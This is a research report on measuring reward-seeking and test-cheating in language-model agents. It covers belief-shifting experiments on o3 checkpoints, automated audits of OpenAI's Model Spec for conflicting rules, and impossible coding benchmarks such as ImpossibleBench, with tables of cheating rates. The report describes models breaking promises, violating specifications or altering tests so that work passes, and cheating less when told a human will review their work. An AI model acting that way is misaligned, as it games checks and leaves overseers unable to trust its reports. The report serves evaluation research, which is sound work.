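The researchers give the grader and the users opposing preferences because a model that read only about the grader's taste might infer that users shared it, or might simply have the feature in mind. They instil these beliefs through training rather than the prompt because a model may recognise a prompt as a test. This resembles sensitivity analysis, except that the researchers vary the agent's beliefs about the reward without changing the reward itself.

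They applied the method to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often it broke the promise:

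| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% |
| late | 87% | 9% |

When the late checkpoint believed that the grader wanted honesty, it looked more honest than the early one. A developer who tested only under those conditions would have wrongly concluded that the late checkpoint was more honest.

To check the method, the researchers measured an open model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after another group trained it to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. However, the trend in o3 was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The invented documents may also have side effects. At the early checkpoint, both sets made the model break its promise less often than before, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty.

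The measure also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid modification and protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks.

Correcting the reward may leave such a goal unchanged. Højmark and colleagues warn that if developers penalise the bad behaviour they find, a reward-seeking model may learn only that the grader now penalises that behaviour, and keep pursuing the grader's approval.

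## Testing language models with conflicting rules and impossible tasks

Language models receive many of their objectives as text. A developer may train a model on a long public rulebook, add instructions for a particular product, and set a task with its own written specification. These requirements can conflict, but a solver cannot read them directly. A developer can instead audit the text for conflicts, or give an agent requirements that are known to conflict and see which one it gives up.

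### Auditing a rulebook

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under one rule, a model editing a user's text should leave alone anything the user didn't ask to change. Under another, code meant for use should typically run without syntax errors. Suppose a user pastes in code containing a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only the code back. The model can either fix the error, which the user didn't ask for, or return code that won't run.

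Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) found this conflict with VeriSpec, a method they describe in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. VeriSpec first splits the document into 405 rules, each made up of a condition and what the model must do when that condition holds. Every rule also has one of five authority levels: root, system, developer, user or guideline. A higher-level rule overrides a lower-level one when they conflict, so VeriSpec compares only rules at the same level.

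The rules form more than 80,000 possible pairs, most of which concern unrelated behaviour. VeriSpec therefore sorts the rules into 45 topics, such as output format, and merges small groups at the same authority level. This leaves 32 units of 5 to 26 rules each. The two rules about code come from different sections of the document, so grouping by section would have separated them.

A language model, Claude Opus 5, then searches each unit for conflicting pairs. For each pair it reports, it must describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply, explain why no response satisfies both, and show that the document's exceptions and examples don't settle the matter. If $P_i$ is the condition of rule $i$ and $Q_i$ is what it demands, two rules conflict when

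$$\text{for some situation } s,\ P_i(s) \text{ and } P_j(s) \text{ hold, but no response satisfies both } Q_i \text{ and } Q_j.$$

Five passes over every unit produced 13 candidate conflicts and cost about 56 dollars. Two reviewers examined each candidate and confirmed five.

Without the burden of proof, the same model working on the same units reported 221 conflicts, of which the reviewers confirmed only three. When Xie and colleagues gave the model the whole document in one prompt and asked for inconsistencies, it reported 16, none of them real. Many false reports overlooked a nearby exception that resolved the apparent conflict.

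### How the audit differs from an IIS

A conflicting pair resembles an IIS, because a response can satisfy either rule but not both. But VeriSpec looks only for pairs. Suppose a medical assistant must answer in at most two sentences, mention every serious risk, and give each risk it mentions its own sentence. If a drug has three serious risks, the assistant can follow any two of these rules but not all three. A search for an IIS would find this conflict, but VeriSpec's definition excludes it. VeriSpec can also miss a conflicting pair if the two rules never appear in the same unit.

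VeriSpec's evidence is also weaker than a Farkas certificate, which anyone can check with arithmetic. VeriSpec relies on arguments written by a language model, and the reviewers rejected eight of the 13.

Even the confirmed conflicts vary in strength. In one, a user describes putting her child at risk and asks the model to say she isn't a bad mother. Xie and colleagues argue that one rule permits polite reassurance and another forbids it as flattery. But the first rule only permits reassurance, so a response that withholds it breaks neither rule. The pair therefore doesn't seem to meet the paper's own definition of a conflict.

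A conflict about legal omissions is more convincing. The model must obey applicable law and tell users about anything it leaves out for legal reasons, but a law could require an omission and also forbid the model from mentioning it.

OpenAI responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally. But the audit covers the Model Spec of 18 August 2026. On 29 October OpenAI reorganised the document around five values and retired much of its detailed style guidance, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Some of the conflicts may have been removed with the old text. The new version also relies more on the model's judgment, so it probably has fewer explicit rules that could conflict, but fewer for an auditor to check.

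### Inferring defects from disagreement

Another way to look for defects in a rulebook is to study how models behave. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger one as their measure of disagreement.

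The reasoning is that if a rulebook is clear and consistent, at least one of several very different answers should comply with it. If they all break it, perhaps no answer can comply. The researchers tested this on five OpenAI models, using the Model Spec of the time. All five failed to comply clearly on 1.1 percent of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1 percent of requests where they disagreed strongly. As with repeated training failures, five noncompliant answers don't prove that no answer can comply.

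The method can raise false alarms. Xie and colleagues point out that models may disagree because their training or abilities differ, and that outsiders don't know which version of the document shaped a given model. The compliance judges were also language models, and they often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48 percent of responses as problematic, while o3 flagged 36 percent.

Measuring disagreement between models can also miss defects, because the models may all resolve a contradiction in the same way. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign of tension between the rules on factual accuracy and the rules on presenting any point of view. Because the models hardly disagreed, only the separate compliance check flagged the case. Even so, the rules might be consistent and the models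 might have disobeyed them.

Sometimes the models give different answers that all follow the rules. When a user asked how to build self-defence tools, every model refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The judges accepted all the answers. This is more like a tie between several optimal solutions than a conflict, and the remedy is to add a preference for the more helpful answer.

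### Translating rules for a logic solver

A solver can prove that written rules conflict once someone translates them into a formal language. This works best for rules with a definite trigger and response. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language that lawyers and ethicists can write, built on the words "when", "then" and "unless". In its example, one rule requires a care robot to call emergency support within two minutes of detecting a fall, and another forbids the call during those two minutes if the emergency level is below 2.

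A model checker, a program that explores the possible sequences of events, finds that the rules clash when the robot detects a fall at level 1. A language model then explains the sequence in ordinary words. In a small study, two groups each resolved all four problems in a set of rules within 25 minutes when they had these explanations. Without them, each group resolved two of four.

Let $F$ mean that a low-level fall occurs and $C$ that the robot calls for support. The rules "if $F$ then $C$" and "if $F$ then not $C$" are consistent, because both hold when no such fall occurs. They conflict only when the analyst adds $F$ as a fact. The two rules and $F$ then form a minimal core, or IIS. VeriSpec's requirement of a concrete situation serves the same purpose as adding $F$.

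*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) translates normative rules into first-order logic and checks them for conflicts and redundancy. The tool in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) analyses the proof that a set of rules is unsatisfiable to produce a readable diagnosis.

A solver can guarantee an answer only in suitably restricted languages. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) use true-or-false statements, linear arithmetic over bounded whole numbers, and rules about a finite list of objects. They look for contradictions among a language model's answers to related questions, but the same languages suit many written rules. When the answers conflict, the solver returns a core, or if it can't, the method uses something like a deletion filter. The core need not be minimal by their definition,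 so an analyst who wants an IIS may have to filter it further. Checking and repairing the answers raised the share of consistent answer sets from 56 to 94 percent.

Translating a rulebook into constraints can lose its most important distinctions. Xie and colleagues mention the difference between "may", "should" and "must", as well as defaults and exceptions. If every "should" becomes a hard constraint, the solver may find conflicts that the rulebook's writers never intended, but leaving out every "should" can hide real conflicts.

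Language models now do much of this translation, and they make many mistakes. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that turns written policies into rules that block an agent's forbidden actions. Automatic checks found structural defects in 37 percent of the candidate rules for an airline and 13 percent of those for a retailer. Rules that pass these checks individually can still block each other, for example if one forbids action A until the agent has done B and another forbids B until the agent has done A.

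*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) uses a solver to check for formal rules that require and forbid the same thing in overlapping circumstances. This check finds contradictions between the rules, but the rules may mistranslate the original text. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes two criteria for the translation: coverage, meaning that every relevant requirement in the text has a formal counterpart, and faithfulness, meaning that the text justifies every formal rule. To test faithfulness, a translator that hasn't seen the original text turns each formal rule back into prose for comparison with the original.

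It is hard to guarantee that a translation covers every rule. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) acknowledges gaps in some of its translated policies. If a rule is missing from the translation, no core can contain it, so the solver may miss a conflict in the original text.

In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) have a language model translate each part of a manual twice, into a model of the procedure and into checks on an agent's actions. In one example, the agent must not order a monitor that is already in stock. A solver searches for sequences of actions that satisfy one translation and violate the other. Any such sequence indicates an error in at least one translation. However, the comparison won't find a misreading that both translations share.

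### Tasks that no agent can complete honestly

An audit can find a conflict, but it doesn't show how an agent will respond to one. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, test this by making ordinary coding tasks infeasible. Each task has a written specification and a set of tests. In the "one-off" version, they change the expected result of a single test, for example to 3 when the specification implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, they add a test that contradicts an existing one.

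The instructions tell the agent to put the specification first and not to modify the tests. No agent can obey both instructions and pass every test, so an agent that passes must have broken at least one instruction. The pass rate is therefore called the cheating rate, and the ideal is zero. With this design, nobody has to judge whether a high score was honest, as they would in an ordinary benchmark.

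The design depends on the altered tests working properly, because an agent can fail a task with broken tests without facing the intended conflict. Zhong and colleagues discarded software-repair tasks in which either the original solution or unchanged code passed the altered tests. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study that used the benchmark, also left out 54 of 348 one-off repair tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the altered test files were broken, including some that didn't compile.

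The leading models of 2025 often cheated, at least on realistic tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off repair tasks, which come from real software projects, but on only 2.9 percent of the one-off versions of short programming problems. The table shows how cheating rates for conflicting tasks depended on the instructions and on whether the agent could stop.

| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
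|---|---|---|---|---|
| stricter instructions | short problems | 92% → 1% | over 85% → 33% | – |
| stricter instructions | software repair | 66% → 54% | – | 55% → 50% |
| option to stop | software repair | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% | much smaller effect |

The strictest instructions told the agent to stop and explain any flawed test, while the option to stop also let it hand the task to a human and end the run at once. Hiding the tests also reduced cheating to almost zero, but it made agents worse at the original tasks. Agents cheated more often on repair tasks whose original versions were easier, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the cheating.

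### Reading the choice as an elastic relaxation

An impossible task resembles an elastic relaxation, because the agent has to violate some requirement and its behaviour shows which one. This analogy is this report's own and doesn't come from Zhong and colleagues.

Suppose an agent behaves as if failing a test costs $p_t$ and breaking the specification costs $p_s$. In an ordinary relaxation the designer sets these prices, whereas here an observer infers them from the agent's choices. Allowing for some randomness, one can use the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model:

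$$\Pr(\text{cheat}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(p_t - p_s)}}.$$

A cheating rate of 50 percent then means that the agent gives the two requirements equal weight. If an agent's weights were fixed, a developer could measure them once and predict what the agent would do in other conflicts between the same requirements.

To test whether an agent attaches a fixed penalty to breaking each requirement, one has to change something that leaves the requirements alone. Changing the pressure on the agent, its audience or the conduct of other agents would be a better test than adding an option to stop. If stopping carries only a small penalty, an agent with fixed penalties will cheat less once it can stop, as GPT-5 and o3 did. Instructions that state a priority aren't suitable either, because they tell the agent how much the developer cares about each requirement.

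The analogy also assumes that the agent notices the conflict. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made 1,036 tasks infeasible by removing the tools that three models had all used in their successful runs. A task might still be solvable without those tools, but human reviewers confirmed that about 94 percent of a sample were infeasible.

Each model had instructions to judge whether the task was feasible before starting. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued in 23.5 percent of cases, and a small Qwen model did so in 73.9 percent. When an agent continues because it overlooked a missing tool, its behavior isn't evidence of its priorities.

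### Results for 2026 models

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicts the specification. In one task, the program should ignore case and punctuation when it checks for palindromes, but one test passes only if it rejects "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone. They also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, but didn't say which requirement took priority. Each model made 120 attempts.

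| Model | Cheated | Clearly explained the conflict when it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

In 97 percent of the cheating runs, two judge models agreed that the agent had recognised the conflict in its reasoning. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-Plus cheated equally often, but Kimi K3 was much more likely to tell the user. The cheating rate therefore doesn't measure honesty about the conflict, which is a further requirement that agents can violate.

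Ozer and Nti then added a sentence telling agents that the specification takes priority, that they should leave the contradictory test failing, and that reporting the conflict is acceptable. No model cheated in any of the 280 runs with this sentence. Without it, the five models that cheated did so in 88 percent of the matching runs. These models were able to follow the specification, but they usually made the tests pass instead when they weren't told which took priority.

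Asking models about their priorities would not have predicted this. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each answered 200 questions about dilemmas at work, such as whether to mark a failing test as skipped, and never chose the shortcut.

### Whether the prices stay fixed

Ozer and Nti also varied how much pressure they put on agents and whether they showed them a notice that a human would review every file change. In the planned analysis of five models, pressure seemed to increase cheating and the notice seemed to reduce it, but neither effect was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Averaging across the models obscures large differences between them, though the comparisons that show this were exploratory.

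*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides stronger evidence that context matters, from 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Most of the agents used gpt-5.6-luna and worked on problems from ImpossibleBench. Their instructions always forbade writing code to fit particular tests and allowed them to abort and explain. Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone.

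The next table combines results from both studies. The last column applies the formula above to the published rates.

| What changed | Model | Cheating rate | Shift in $p_t - p_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| statement that work passing the tests is accepted | gpt-5.6-luna | 6% → 44% | +2.5 |
| sight of a teammate's accepted cheat | gpt-5.6-luna | 44% → 96% | +3.4 |
| note that an audit reversed the acceptance | gpt-5.6-luna | 96% → 68% | −2.4 |
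| notice of human review | Kimi K3 | 95% → 43% | −3.2 |
| notice of human review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% → 75% | −2.4 |
| notice of human review | Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% → 70% | +0.1 |

A shift of 2.3 multiplies or divides the odds of cheating by ten, so most of these shifts are large. The specification, the tests and the rule against cheating stayed the same, so fixed weights on these requirements don't describe how gpt-5.6-luna, Kimi K3 or GPT-5.6 Sol behave. A developer who measures one of these models' cheating rate in one set of circumstances should expect a different rate in others.

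A teammate's cheat also shows the agent how to pass, so the agent may copy it because cheating has become easier. This probably explains part of the effect, since 68 percent of agents still cheated after the audit note. But the note reduced cheating by 28 percentage points without changing the code that agents could copy.

Agents also cheated more often after seeing a cheat accepted earlier in the conversation. When they moved on to a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents who hadn't seen an accepted cheat. The difference was much smaller when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, at 39 percent against 32 percent.

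Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in either study. In Vaid's experiments, it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs that showed an accepted cheat. Its choices are consistent with fixed trade-off rates but don't determine those rates. As with ranging, they show only that none of these conditions crossed the threshold, not how close any came. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another.

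The results also depend on which requirement the researchers measure. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave seven repair tasks from ImpossibleBench to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents edited a protected test in only 3 of 202 runs, all after a forged message that a human had authorised the edit. This is compatible with GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate of 86 percent because Zhang counted only edits to the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol never edited the test file in Ozer and Nti's experiment either, but violated the specification instead.

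The wording of the instructions affected what agents did even when they didn't change the tests. Claude Fable 5.1 referred the problem to a human in all 53 runs under Zhang's own instructions, but in only 6 of 28 runs with wording from ImpossibleBench that tells agents to stop if a test is flawed. A developer who wants to hear about conflicts should therefore tell the agent to report them as well as to stop.

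None of these experiments varied whether agents suspected that they were being evaluated. Suspicion could matter a great deal, because a test that contradicts its specification may look planted. The notice of human review comes closest, but it only told agents that somebody would look at their work. It made DeepSeek V4 Pro think about detection more often but did not make it cheat significantly less.

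Højmark and colleagues' method of instilling beliefs through training could in principle be adapted to study whether a model's cheating depends on why it thinks a test is contradictory. One copy of the model would learn that contradictory tests are usually deliberate evaluations, and another that they are usually ordinary mistakes. If the copies cheated at different rates, a low cheating rate on impossible tasks would be poor evidence of how the model behaves when a real project contains a faulty test.
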